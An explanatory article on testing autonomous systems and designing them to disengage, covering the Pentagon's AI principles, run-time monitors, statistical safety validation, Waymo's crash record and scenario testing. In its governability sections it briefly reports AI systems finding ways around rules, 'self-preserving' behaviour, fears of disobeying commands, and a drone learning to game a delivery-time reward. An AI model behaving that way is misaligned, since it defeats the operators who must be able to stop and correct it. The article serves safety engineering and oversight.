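# Testing autonomous systems for safety, security and effectiveness, and designing them to disengage when they misbehave

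## What does it mean to call an autonomous system reliable and able to disengage?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, some weapons, and software agents that write and run code. Many use artificial intelligence (AI), but autonomy does not require it. In the 1980s the US military worked on Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, unmanned aircraft designed to hunt enemy radars. Neither contained AI, but both would count as autonomous weapons under current US policy.

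Since no person checks each action, the people who build, buy and regulate these systems want assurance that a system will work properly in the conditions it was built for, and that it can be stopped if it starts doing something nobody wanted. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted both as principles for its use of AI, calling them "reliable" and "governable". The wording changed before adoption, and the dropped words point to several of the hard questions about testing and stopping such systems.

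### How the wording came about

The principles originated in a labour dispute at Google, where some 4,000 employees petitioned the company in 2018 to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI. Google let the contract lapse. According to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019), the Pentagon's leaders feared more such resistance from the companies whose talent they needed. They asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers under the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles.

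When the Defense Innovation Board met to vote on 31 October 2019, the draft before it required an ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) recounts that Danny Hillis, a board member with long experience of building AI systems, wanted the word "human" in the sentence. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* quotes him telling the meeting that such systems discover "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them", and that some of this behaviour is "kind of self-preserving". The board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record a debate that "swirled around the 'off switch question'" and then a vote with all in favour. The compromise wording was "human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

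The Department of Defense dropped the phrase four months later, when it adopted its own version of the principles. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers adapting the language to the department and maintained that "the spirit and intent" had survived, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. The table compares the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* with the department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

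| Point | Board's draft, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of testing | "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| Properties to test | safety, security, robustness | safety, security, effectiveness |
| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Means of stopping | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
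| Grounds for stopping | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

The department more or less went back to the sentence on stopping that the board had amended. According to Klare, some board members had thought that sentence left too much to chance.

The principles still underlie what the department calls Responsible AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, but how much weight they carry is less clear. A January 2026 strategy recast the term under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense One (2026) reported. Officials also concede that some AI projects do not follow the department's guidelines closely, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

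### Reliable

The adopted version of "reliable" combines three properties. A system is safe if it does not expose people, property or its surroundings to an unacceptable risk of harm. It is secure if it withstands deliberate interference. It is effective if it does what its users need in the conditions where they need it.

These come apart easily. Take a drone that delivers medicines from a pharmacy.

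- Suppose it lands at the first gust of wind, always gently and always clear of people, and nobody can break into its control link. It is safe and secure, and on a breezy day the medicines do not arrive.
- Suppose instead that it flies well in wind and never comes near anyone, but obeys any radio command in the right format. A thief with a transmitter can bring it down, quite gently, in the wrong garden. It is safe and effective without being secure.
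- Or suppose nobody can hijack it and every parcel arrives on time, but it has no means of detecting a toddler on the lawn where it sets down. That drone is secure and effective, and it is not safe.

So a good result on one property, or on two, is no evidence about the one left over.

Robustness is how well a system performs when circumstances change. The department dropped the term from its guidance, an omission that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted in a 2022 paper. CSET considered this a real gap because AI systems can work well under controlled conditions but fail outside a narrow set of assumptions, and a military opponent will look for those failures. The pharmacy's drone might complete every test delivery over a dry suburb in June but fail in January, when snow covers the landing marks.

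Still, replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" has some benefit, because a system can perform consistently across conditions without performing well, and testing for effectiveness checks how well it performs. The department's purchasing reviews also already use the word, which may be why the lawyers liked it. Testing for effectiveness covers robustness only if the testers choose a wide enough range of conditions, and the adopted text does not specify that range.

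The change from "domain of use" to "uses" has attracted less comment, but it bears on the same point. Delivering medicines is a use, whereas a domain includes conditions, such as delivering parcels of up to two kilograms, by day, in light wind, over the mapped part of one town. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and task in which the makers intend a system to work. Without a stated domain, nobody can tell which future flights a test result covers. The board admitted that defining the domain can be "incredibly difficult" for some machine-learning systems, particularly those that go on learning after release.

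Inside the domain, testers verify and validate the system. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, the written list of what it must do. Validation checks that it also does what its users need in real conditions, or, in the board's definition, "in the most realistic environment achievable". If the specification requires the drone to land within a metre of a marker, engineers can verify this by measuring a few hundred landings. To validate the drone, they might lend it to the pharmacy for a month and find that half the customers live in flats and have nowhere to put a marker.

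Summaries of the principle tend to lose this distinction. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained "reliable" as doing what the system "has been programmed to do" within its domain (CNAS, 2019), which covers only verification. The board described reliable systems as ones that "appropriately, safely, and robustly act within their domain". This is much more demanding, because a system can consistently carry out a bad instruction without acting appropriately or safely.

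Machine learning makes both jobs harder. Engineers can write down a landing tolerance, but they teach a vision system to recognize a person mostly through examples, so there may be no complete written requirement to verify against. The board judged traditional methods insufficient for some learning systems and expected some verification to happen at run time, while the system is in use.

### Governable

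"Reliable" describes a system's behaviour inside its domain, and the board also wanted systems to be governable "when they move outside of their domain of use". It wrote that AI systems will fail and that "they may fail in surprising ways". For risky tasks, it wanted systems that could detect when they had left their domain and then either ask a human operator for guidance or halt.

The department deleted the words "human or automated" from the board's draft. This looks like the most serious of the edits, and Air Force Times picked it out as potentially contentious, but it matters less than that suggests because the draft had never required a human to be involved. Its "or" meant that an automatic stop would also have satisfied it. Michael McQuade, who led the work on the principles, said that the language was neutral between a person, a conventional program and an AI at the off switch.

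What the adopted text does leave open is where the ability to stop the system must sit. It could belong to the machine itself, to a separate program watching it, to a commander, or to the manufacturer. Shanahan's plain-language version, which PBS quoted, was that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system that misbehaves. That is about as much as the text supports. (Whether a person could act quickly enough is a separate problem.)

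Replacing "harm or disruption" with "consequences" formally widened the duty but made it vaguer in practice. An engineer can list harms and build detectors for some of them, but unintended consequences also include harmless ones and ones that nobody has thought of. Shanahan defended the breadth of the principles, arguing that specific restrictions would go out of date. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studies AI in warfare, told PBS that the principles looked like "a bit of an ethics-washing project". She was criticizing the word "appropriate" in another of the five principles, but "unintended" is open to a similar complaint because the adopted text does not identify whose intentions count.

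### Three sources of unintended behaviour

Unintended behaviour is most usefully defined as behaviour that the designers or operators did not want, even if the written specification does not forbid it. It can arise in three ways, and what an automatic check can do depends on which of them is involved.

Suppose the drone's specification requires it to climb to sixty metres and fly straight back to the depot when it loses its radio link.

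One day a height sensor sticks and the drone flies home at twenty metres, through the branches of a tree. This is a fault, and the drone has violated its specification.

On another day, a thief jams the link and broadcasts counterfeit satellite-navigation signals. The drone's return flight then ends at a car park the thief chose instead of at home. This is interference by an attacker, and every component may be working correctly.

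Then a hospital on the route opens a rooftop helicopter pad. The link drops, and the drone climbs to sixty metres and flies straight back, as the rule requires. This takes it across the path of a landing helicopter. The specification is wrong, even though nothing has broken and nobody has attacked the drone.

A run-time monitor is a component that watches the system in use and raises an alarm when the system breaks a stated condition. A monitor with its own height sensor catches the fault at once, because the drone is at twenty metres when it should be at sixty. It might detect the thief's counterfeit position if that position disagrees with the drone's other instruments, although a careful attacker will try to keep the disagreement small. In the helicopter case, the monitor raises no alarm because the height is correct and the course is straight. The engineers didn't have a helicopter pad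 in mind when they wrote either the rule or the check. The monitor would catch the error only by luck, for example if someone had already drawn a no-fly circle around the hospital after complaints about noise.

Milo Medin, a Google vice president on the board, proposed a separate supervisor that would enforce a short list of things the system must never do. Medin told reporters that the supervisor could be ordinary software with predictable if-then rules, or even hardware that makes certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense cited the interrupter gear on early fighter planes as a precedent. It kept the machine gun from firing when a propeller blade was in the way.

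Such a supervisor works from outcomes, so it does not inherit every mistake in the instructions. The rule "never approach a helicopter pad" would stop the drone whichever instruction had sent it there. The gear's designers knew precisely which single outcome they had to prevent, but a drone over a town has many outcomes to avoid, and the list will include only those that the people who wrote it thought of. Validation in realistic conditions is better at finding a wrong specification, but it also finds only the errors that come up during the trial.

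The problem is worse when a system learns by pursuing a goal, because it is in effect searching for any behavior that the stated goal allows. Hillis's remark about tricky ways around the rules describes this case. If designers reward the drone for short delivery times but forget to include the condition of the parcel, it may well learn to drop medicines from a height.

The best argument for having kept the word "escalation" is that systems can escalate a conflict even when each one works as specified. The board worried about a "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other faster than people can follow. If two defensive systems each had instructions to answer a hostile act with a slightly stronger one, both could follow their specifications while moving towards a war that neither government wanted, and a monitor on either machine would detect no fault. Klare explains that arms-control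 experts cared particularly about the "governable" principle because it bears on whether commanders can prevent unintended escalation, above all in a nuclear crisis. The phrase "unintended behavior" still logically covers such a case, but nothing in the adopted text prompts a contractor to look for it.

### Disengaging and deactivating

Both versions join "disengage" and "deactivate" with "or", as though they were near-synonyms. To disengage a system is to stop its autonomous function and either pass control to a person or a backup controller, or put the system in a safe state, where it can remain without unacceptable risk. A backup controller is a simpler and better understood controller that takes over after an alarm. To deactivate a system is to switch it off or make it permanently harmless.

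Disengaging the drone at sixty metres might mean that a basic autopilot takes over, holds it level and lowers it onto open ground. Deactivating it means that the motors stop and it falls, possibly onto someone below. Once the drone is on the ground in the thief's car park, deactivation becomes more attractive. With a software agent, disengaging could mean suspending its permission to act and handing the unfinished task to an employee, while deactivating could mean ending the program and cancelling its passwords.

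The right choice also depends on the type of system. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, urged the board to require that autonomous systems deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their human operators. That is reasonable for a weapon circling in search of a target, but a parcel drone that loses contact above a busy street should make a controlled landing instead of shutting off.

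The board considered requiring that people be able to disable an AI system completely, but decided against it. In a footnote, it explained that the armed forces already use weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher bar for AI systems "could constrain the Department". In the same footnote, the board granted that fears of systems learning to disobey commands are "not unreasonable". The adopted text leaves the question unresolved, since an AI-guided missile that nobody can recall after launch fails the "governable" principle if it is read literally but might pass on the board's reasoning.

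## How much real-world testing would show that a system is safe?

The most direct way to validate an autonomous system is to run it in real conditions and count how often it causes harm. The rarer the harm, the longer this takes. American drivers cover roughly 90 million miles for every death on the road, so a small test fleet could run for years without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than the drivers it would replace.

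### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same small chance r of a fatal failure in every mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving one mile without a fatal failure is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−rn) when r is small.

Now let r be the highest rate the testers would accept. They want a test so long that a car at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing by luck, which is what statisticians call 95% confidence:

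- exp(−rn) = 0.05
- rn = ln 20, or about 3.0
- n ≈ 3/r

The test car must drive without failing for the distance in which a car with the highest acceptable failure rate would fail three times on average.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to driverless cars. To show that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Reported injuries and crashes are more common, so the distances are shorter, at 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. California requires 50,000 miles at each testing phase for light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers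 to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By the same formula, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that crashes happen less than once in about 17,000 miles, while human drivers have a reported crash about every 530,000 miles.

The 95% means that a car worse than the limit would fail the test at least nineteen times out of twenty. It is not the probability that a car that passes is safe, which also depends on how plausible the car's safety was before the test.

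This distance is also a minimum, because it assumes no deaths during the test. One death raises the 3.0 to about 4.7 and the distance to about 435 million miles. The result applies only to the operational design domain in which the car drove those miles.

Kalra and Paddock warned that the death rate for human drivers, which had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, might keep falling. Instead, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, with 1.34 in 2022. That higher rate reduces the required distance to about 224 million miles.

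### Proving an improvement

A car that passes this test is probably no worse than a human driver, but showing that it is better can take much longer. If the car kills 20% fewer people, it would average 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles, compared with three for human drivers. That difference is too small to detect in one run of the test.

The test distance needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates. For a 20% improvement, Kalra and Paddock found that 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for their hundred cars, and for a 5% improvement it would take 215 billion miles.

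A large improvement in safety takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a small one. If a car killed 80% fewer people per mile than human drivers do, a little under 600 million miles would probably be enough to show that it was safer. This estimate uses exact probabilities because the RAND shortcut fails when the expected number of deaths is small.

### The older limits, from aircraft software

Aviation engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would fail about once in ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take more than 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with ten thousand copies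 running at once.

Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate would not make the testing short enough to be practical. In one experimental program, the chance of failure fell from 98% per input after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation target, and the last bug alone would take 340,000 years to find.

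Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Proving that three versions fail independently, at the level aviation needs, takes as much testing as proving the system's safety directly.

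According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure.

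Road driving is a less extreme case than air travel. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, human driving causes about one death per 3.7 million hours, whereas airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit on testing from their earlier paper. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical, and a large taxi fleet can do a great deal.

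### Adding what the engineers already know

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a short test can support a strong claim only if the assessor already has a strong belief in the system's reliability, with scientific grounds for it. Bayesian statistics can combine such a belief with test results, but it normally needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. If the assessor fills in those probabilities with a mathematically convenient curve, the result may depend heavily on the choice of curve.

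Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a method for avoiding this problem called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, for instance that they are 90% sure the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. Many probability curves fit that statement, and the assessor must use the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

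If nobody dies in the test, the worst case puts the 90% on a car with exactly a hundredth of the human fatality rate, and the other 10% on a car only just worse than a human driver, the bad car that testing is least likely to expose. The odds on the good car start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which is 95%. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about exp(rn), where r is the human fatality rate per mile. That factor must reach 19/9, or 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who gives the good car only a 10% chance starts at 1 to 9, must multiply the odds by 171, and needs 476 million miles.

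So the method can cut the RAND distance to a quarter or nearly double it. The saving is smaller than it looks, because someone who starts out 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is already at least 90% sure that it is safer than them. Driving the 69 million miles only raises that confidence from 90% to 95%.

The main dispute is over where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation and on a backup system simple enough to verify by conventional methods, together with the record of how often systems verified that way proved sound. They concede that justifying such strong beliefs still needs research. They also assume, as Kalra and Paddock did, that the failure rate is constant and that miles are independent. Given the assessor's starting beliefs, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim of a failure rate lower than the hundredth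 they began with.

One death during testing raises the distance required under this method from 69 million miles to roughly 1.6 billion. This is because, in the worst case, the 90% now falls on an almost perfect car, one with a single death in a thousand trillion miles, and a death in testing all but rules that car out. Few engineers believe a car could be that safe, and an assessor willing to exclude the possibility in advance would need fewer miles.

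### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That distance looked unreachable in 2016. Kalra and Paddock had argued that nobody could collect this much evidence before release, and they were right, because Waymo collected it while already carrying passengers.

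Waymo compares the number of crashes its taxis have, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human rates come from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties. They exclude freeways and are weighted towards the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. Waymo's staff did much of the analysis, but the crash counts come from reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data for others to check.

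| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo shows its intervals as error bars. The ranges in the table instead come from applying the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events, to Waymo's crash totals. This calculation assumes the human crash rate is known exactly, so the ranges account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

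All three results are far outside what chance could produce. Even the last row compares about three Waymo crashes with an expected 58. Waymo's advantage varies by crash type, however. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures are 169 and 88, and these crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. Its results are consistent with the large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, although a mix cannot establish the overall crash rate.

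Waymo includes deaths in the last row but does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The RAND figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody has died, so Waymo's 271 million miles do not mean that the question is nearly settled. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for city taxis, because it includes freeways and country roads. It counts deaths against the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas a fleet's count includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars, and the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If Waymo's cars do cut deaths by 80%, about twice the present distance might be enough to show it.

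The same limit appears in single cities. In Atlanta, Waymo's injury and airbag results were statistically significant after 5.4 million miles, but average human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). By June Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles there with no serious crashes, a 100% reduction, but an average human driver would have roughly a 15% chance of driving that far without one.

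### Do software updates break the count?

Waymo drove those 271 million miles with many software versions, and the current one drove only the last part of that distance. A critic can fairly object that most of the record describes earlier versions. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failure shows that it hasn't.

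Zhao and colleagues calculated how much the old version's miles count toward showing that a new version is safe. For the car with 69 million clean miles and the 90% prior belief, the old miles carry over in full if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the original car needed with no earlier version's miles to count.

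Waymo replies that pooling data is normal in road-safety research, where studies of automatic braking combine data from several manufacturers, and that splitting the miles by release would leave too few to analyse. Most of the miles are also recent. Waymo judges each release separately before deployment, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

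Waymo's pooled record is evidence about the process by which it builds and approves software. It supports confidence in a new release only to the extent that this process has reliably produced good ones. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for that confidence. An observer who starts out ignorant and sees n successes in n attempts should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes eighteen good releases in a row to reach 95%.

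The objection matters less for more common outcomes, because new miles accumulate so quickly. Average human drivers would have three injury crashes in about 800,000 miles of this driving, and three serious-injury crashes in about 14 million. Waymo drives millions of miles a week. If it installed a software release across its whole fleet that drove no better than a person, it would see the problem in the injury figures within days and probably in the serious-injury figures within a month or two, though people would be hurt in the meantime. A release that doubled a very low death rate could go unnoticed for years.

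### Is the human benchmark a fair match?

The percentage reduction depends on the human benchmark as much as on Waymo's own injury rate. Waymo's rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are close, at 0.67 and 0.56 injuries per million miles. But the reduction is 90% in San Francisco, where the human benchmark is 6.71, and 71% in Phoenix, where it is 1.95.

Some possible errors are easy to estimate. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo scales up the human injury figure. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's injury figure could also be lower because its taxis sometimes drive empty, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the airbag reduction is just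 as large. Time of day is harder to correct for because the traffic estimates are annual averages.

A more serious complaint is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and cars of every age. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports, over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

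No comparable figure exists for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, which allows a rough limit. Subtracting 41% from the benchmark for serious crashes still leaves about 0.12 per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.01. The true reductions could be many percentage points smaller than the published ones, but the human injury rate would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear. The comparison excludes freeways and snow, so these results don't extend to them.

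### Why counts of human takeovers mislead

Before a company removes the driver, it usually tests with a person behind the wheel who can take control. California has long required companies to report these takeovers, which it calls disengagements. They are far more frequent than crashes, so companies can measure their rate sooner, and the rate generally falls as the technology matures.

The takeover rate is still a bad measure of safety. Suppose one company's test drivers take over at every odd lane change and record fifty takeovers in 10,000 miles, while another's wait to see what happens and record five. The second company looks ten times better but may well have the worse car. Zhao and colleagues point out that the count includes harmless interventions by nervous drivers and misses dangerous moments that neither the car nor the driver noticed. As the car improves, its driver may also trust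 it more and pay less attention, so the count can fall partly because supervision is getting worse. A company that wants a better figure can tell its drivers to intervene less, which makes testing more dangerous. Even a rate that has fallen for years doesn't guarantee anything about the latest update.

The figures also omit the fleets with the most experience, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does not require these reports for cars operating under deployment permits. Engineers can still study each takeover as a near miss and fix what caused it.

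The department proposed replacing the counts with more precise measures and adopted new regulations in April 2026. Companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Hard braking depends less on how cautious the test driver is, but someone still has to show that cars that brake hard less often also injure fewer people.

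## How are rare and dangerous situations tested?

In scenario-based testing, engineers list situations that could go badly, stage them and check what the system does. This is faster than counting harm on ordinary roads, where most miles are uneventful.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) started from a written description of one such situation and went on to test it with a real car on a test track. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses in front of it, stops partway and then walks on.

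### From a hazard to a test

Testers begin with the operational design domain because it determines which situations the system has to handle. For the right turn, the domain might be daylight driving on town streets with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour.

Next comes hazard analysis. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. It has four steps:

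1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses. Here the loss is an injured pedestrian, and the hazard is a car moving too close to one.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows what commands what and which information comes back. The planning software commands the brakes, while cameras and a laser scanner (lidar) supply the positions of people nearby.
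3. They take each command in turn and ask when it would create the hazard. A command can be missing when the car needs it, present when it does harm, too early or late, or too short or long.
4. They work out what could lead the controller to issue the unsafe command, such as a wrong estimate of where the pedestrian is.

Analysts who ask how braking for "too short" a time could be dangerous are led to the case of the hesitating pedestrian. The car stops, the person pauses, and the software predicts that the way will stay clear and releases the brakes. Every part may be working as designed, so an analyst who only asked how each part could break would probably miss this case. STPA still covers only what the analysts included in the diagram.

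Engineers then assign numbers to the scenario. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of detail. A functional scenario is a plain sentence, and an abstract one puts it in machine-readable form. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete one gives it a single value. In Fremont and colleagues' logical scenario, the pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres before stopping, and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds.

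A simulator can easily run many concrete versions of a scenario, but testers need a rule that defines failure. Fremont and colleagues required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs broke this rule, and the failures followed no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have found.

Track tests take far more time and labour than simulated ones. Eight people needed half a day to set up the junction with a motorised dummy, and another half day for about 25 runs. The team therefore took only seven cases to the track: two that had failed in simulation, three that had come close, and two that looked comfortably safe. In one run, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy hesitated, and then hit it. The software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

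Road tests come last. Nobody can stage a near-collision with a real pedestrian on a public road, so these tests are more useful for finding situations the engineers had not listed.

### What coverage leaves out

Coverage is the share of the listed situations that the testers have tried. When parameters are continuous, testers usually divide each range into steps and count the combinations. Three parameters with ten steps each make 1,000 combinations, but ten parameters make 10 billion, so full coverage soon becomes impractical.

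Coverage is measured only against the situations on the list, so even full coverage can miss dangers the list leaves out. Fremont and colleagues, for example, fixed the pedestrian's walking speed at one metre per second. A car that passed every combination of their three parameters would score 100% even if it hit every child who ran, and the tests would not reveal this unless running were added to the list.

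Regulators' lists have the same limit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out tests for cars that park themselves. In one, testers place the smallest road user that the car can detect in eight positions, such as within a metre of the top of a ramp. Stopping in all eight cases doesn't show that the car would stop for a cable hanging from the ceiling, because the list doesn't include one. The approval authority can demand extra tests, but only for hazards that someone has thought of.

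Coverage also doesn't account for how often each situation occurs. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the bugs each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix dozens of those bugs and barely improve safety. Similarly, Fremont and colleagues drew every delay and distance in their ranges with equal probability. Real pedestrians don't behave like that, so the 2% is not an estimate of a crash rate.

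Field driving can show how often unlisted situations occur, but not what the car will do in the next new one. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. If a fleet records 10,000 right turns and 20 of them are of a kind seen only once, about one in 500 further turns will be of a new kind.

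### Estimating a one-in-a-million failure

To get from scenarios to a failure rate, testers must draw situations according to how often they occur. The simplest way is plain sampling, in which they run n random situations and divide the number of failures by n. If the true failure probability p is small, the relative error of the result (its standard deviation divided by p) is about 1/√(np). For a failure rate of one in a million and an error of 10%:

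- 1/√(np) = 0.1
- np = 100
- n = 100 million

To measure the failure rate, the testers need about 100 failures. Each takes about a million runs, so they need about 100 million runs in total. By the zero-failure bound, 3 million runs without a failure would show that the rate is probably below one in a million.

Importance sampling gets the failures sooner. The testers draw situations from a different distribution, q, in which dangerous ones are more common, and then scale each failure down by the same factor:

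estimate = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the situation in run i, F(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't, p(xᵢ) is how likely the situation is on the road, and q(xᵢ) is how likely it is in the test.

Suppose a pedestrian hesitates in one of every 10,000 right turns, and the car hits 1% of the pedestrians who hesitate. That is one crash per million turns. A tester makes the simulated pedestrian hesitate in half the runs, which is 5,000 times as often as on the road, and corrects for this by counting each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. In 20,000 runs the car hits about 100 pedestrians, so the estimated crash rate is 100/5,000 divided by 20,000, or one in a million. The error is again about 10%, but with 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

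The method is right on average only if q gives some probability to every situation in which the car can crash. Suppose the car also crashes once in a million turns because low sun blinds its camera, and the tester has simulated only midday. The true crash rate is then two in a million, but the estimate still comes out at one in a million, with an estimated error of 10%. More runs would only narrow the error around the wrong number, and nothing in the results would show that the low-sun crashes are missing.

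Including low sun too rarely is nearly as bad as leaving it out. If it occurs in one real turn in 1,000 but only one simulated turn in 100,000, about four in five sets of 20,000 runs will contain no low sun and give the same wrong answer as leaving it out. Very occasionally, a set will contain a low-sun crash, which is weighted a hundredfold or more and makes the estimate thousands of times too high. The average over many sets would be correct, but that is little help to a tester who can run only one.

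Importance sampling works less well when a failure builds up through many small errors, as driving crashes often do. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses multilevel splitting instead. The tester sets a series of thresholds, each closer to a crash, and estimates the chance of reaching each one from the one before. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of a crash. Six stages with a one-in-ten chance each give one in a million, and each stage needs far fewer runs than estimating that probability directly. In the paper's driving experiments, this method beat both plain sampling and importance sampling.

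### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers who are still fixing a system may care less about the failure rate than about which failure to fix first. For this purpose, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018).

A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and reward, controls everything around the system under test, such as the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the sensors. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance. The simulator applies it, simulates the system's reaction, and returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has happened. The program's reward at each step is the logarithm of that probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure,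 the one with the highest total is the most likely. A run that ends without a failure incurs a penalty. In the standard version described by *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the penalty is the distance by which the system avoided failure. A near miss therefore incurs a smaller penalty than a wide one, which guides the search towards collisions.

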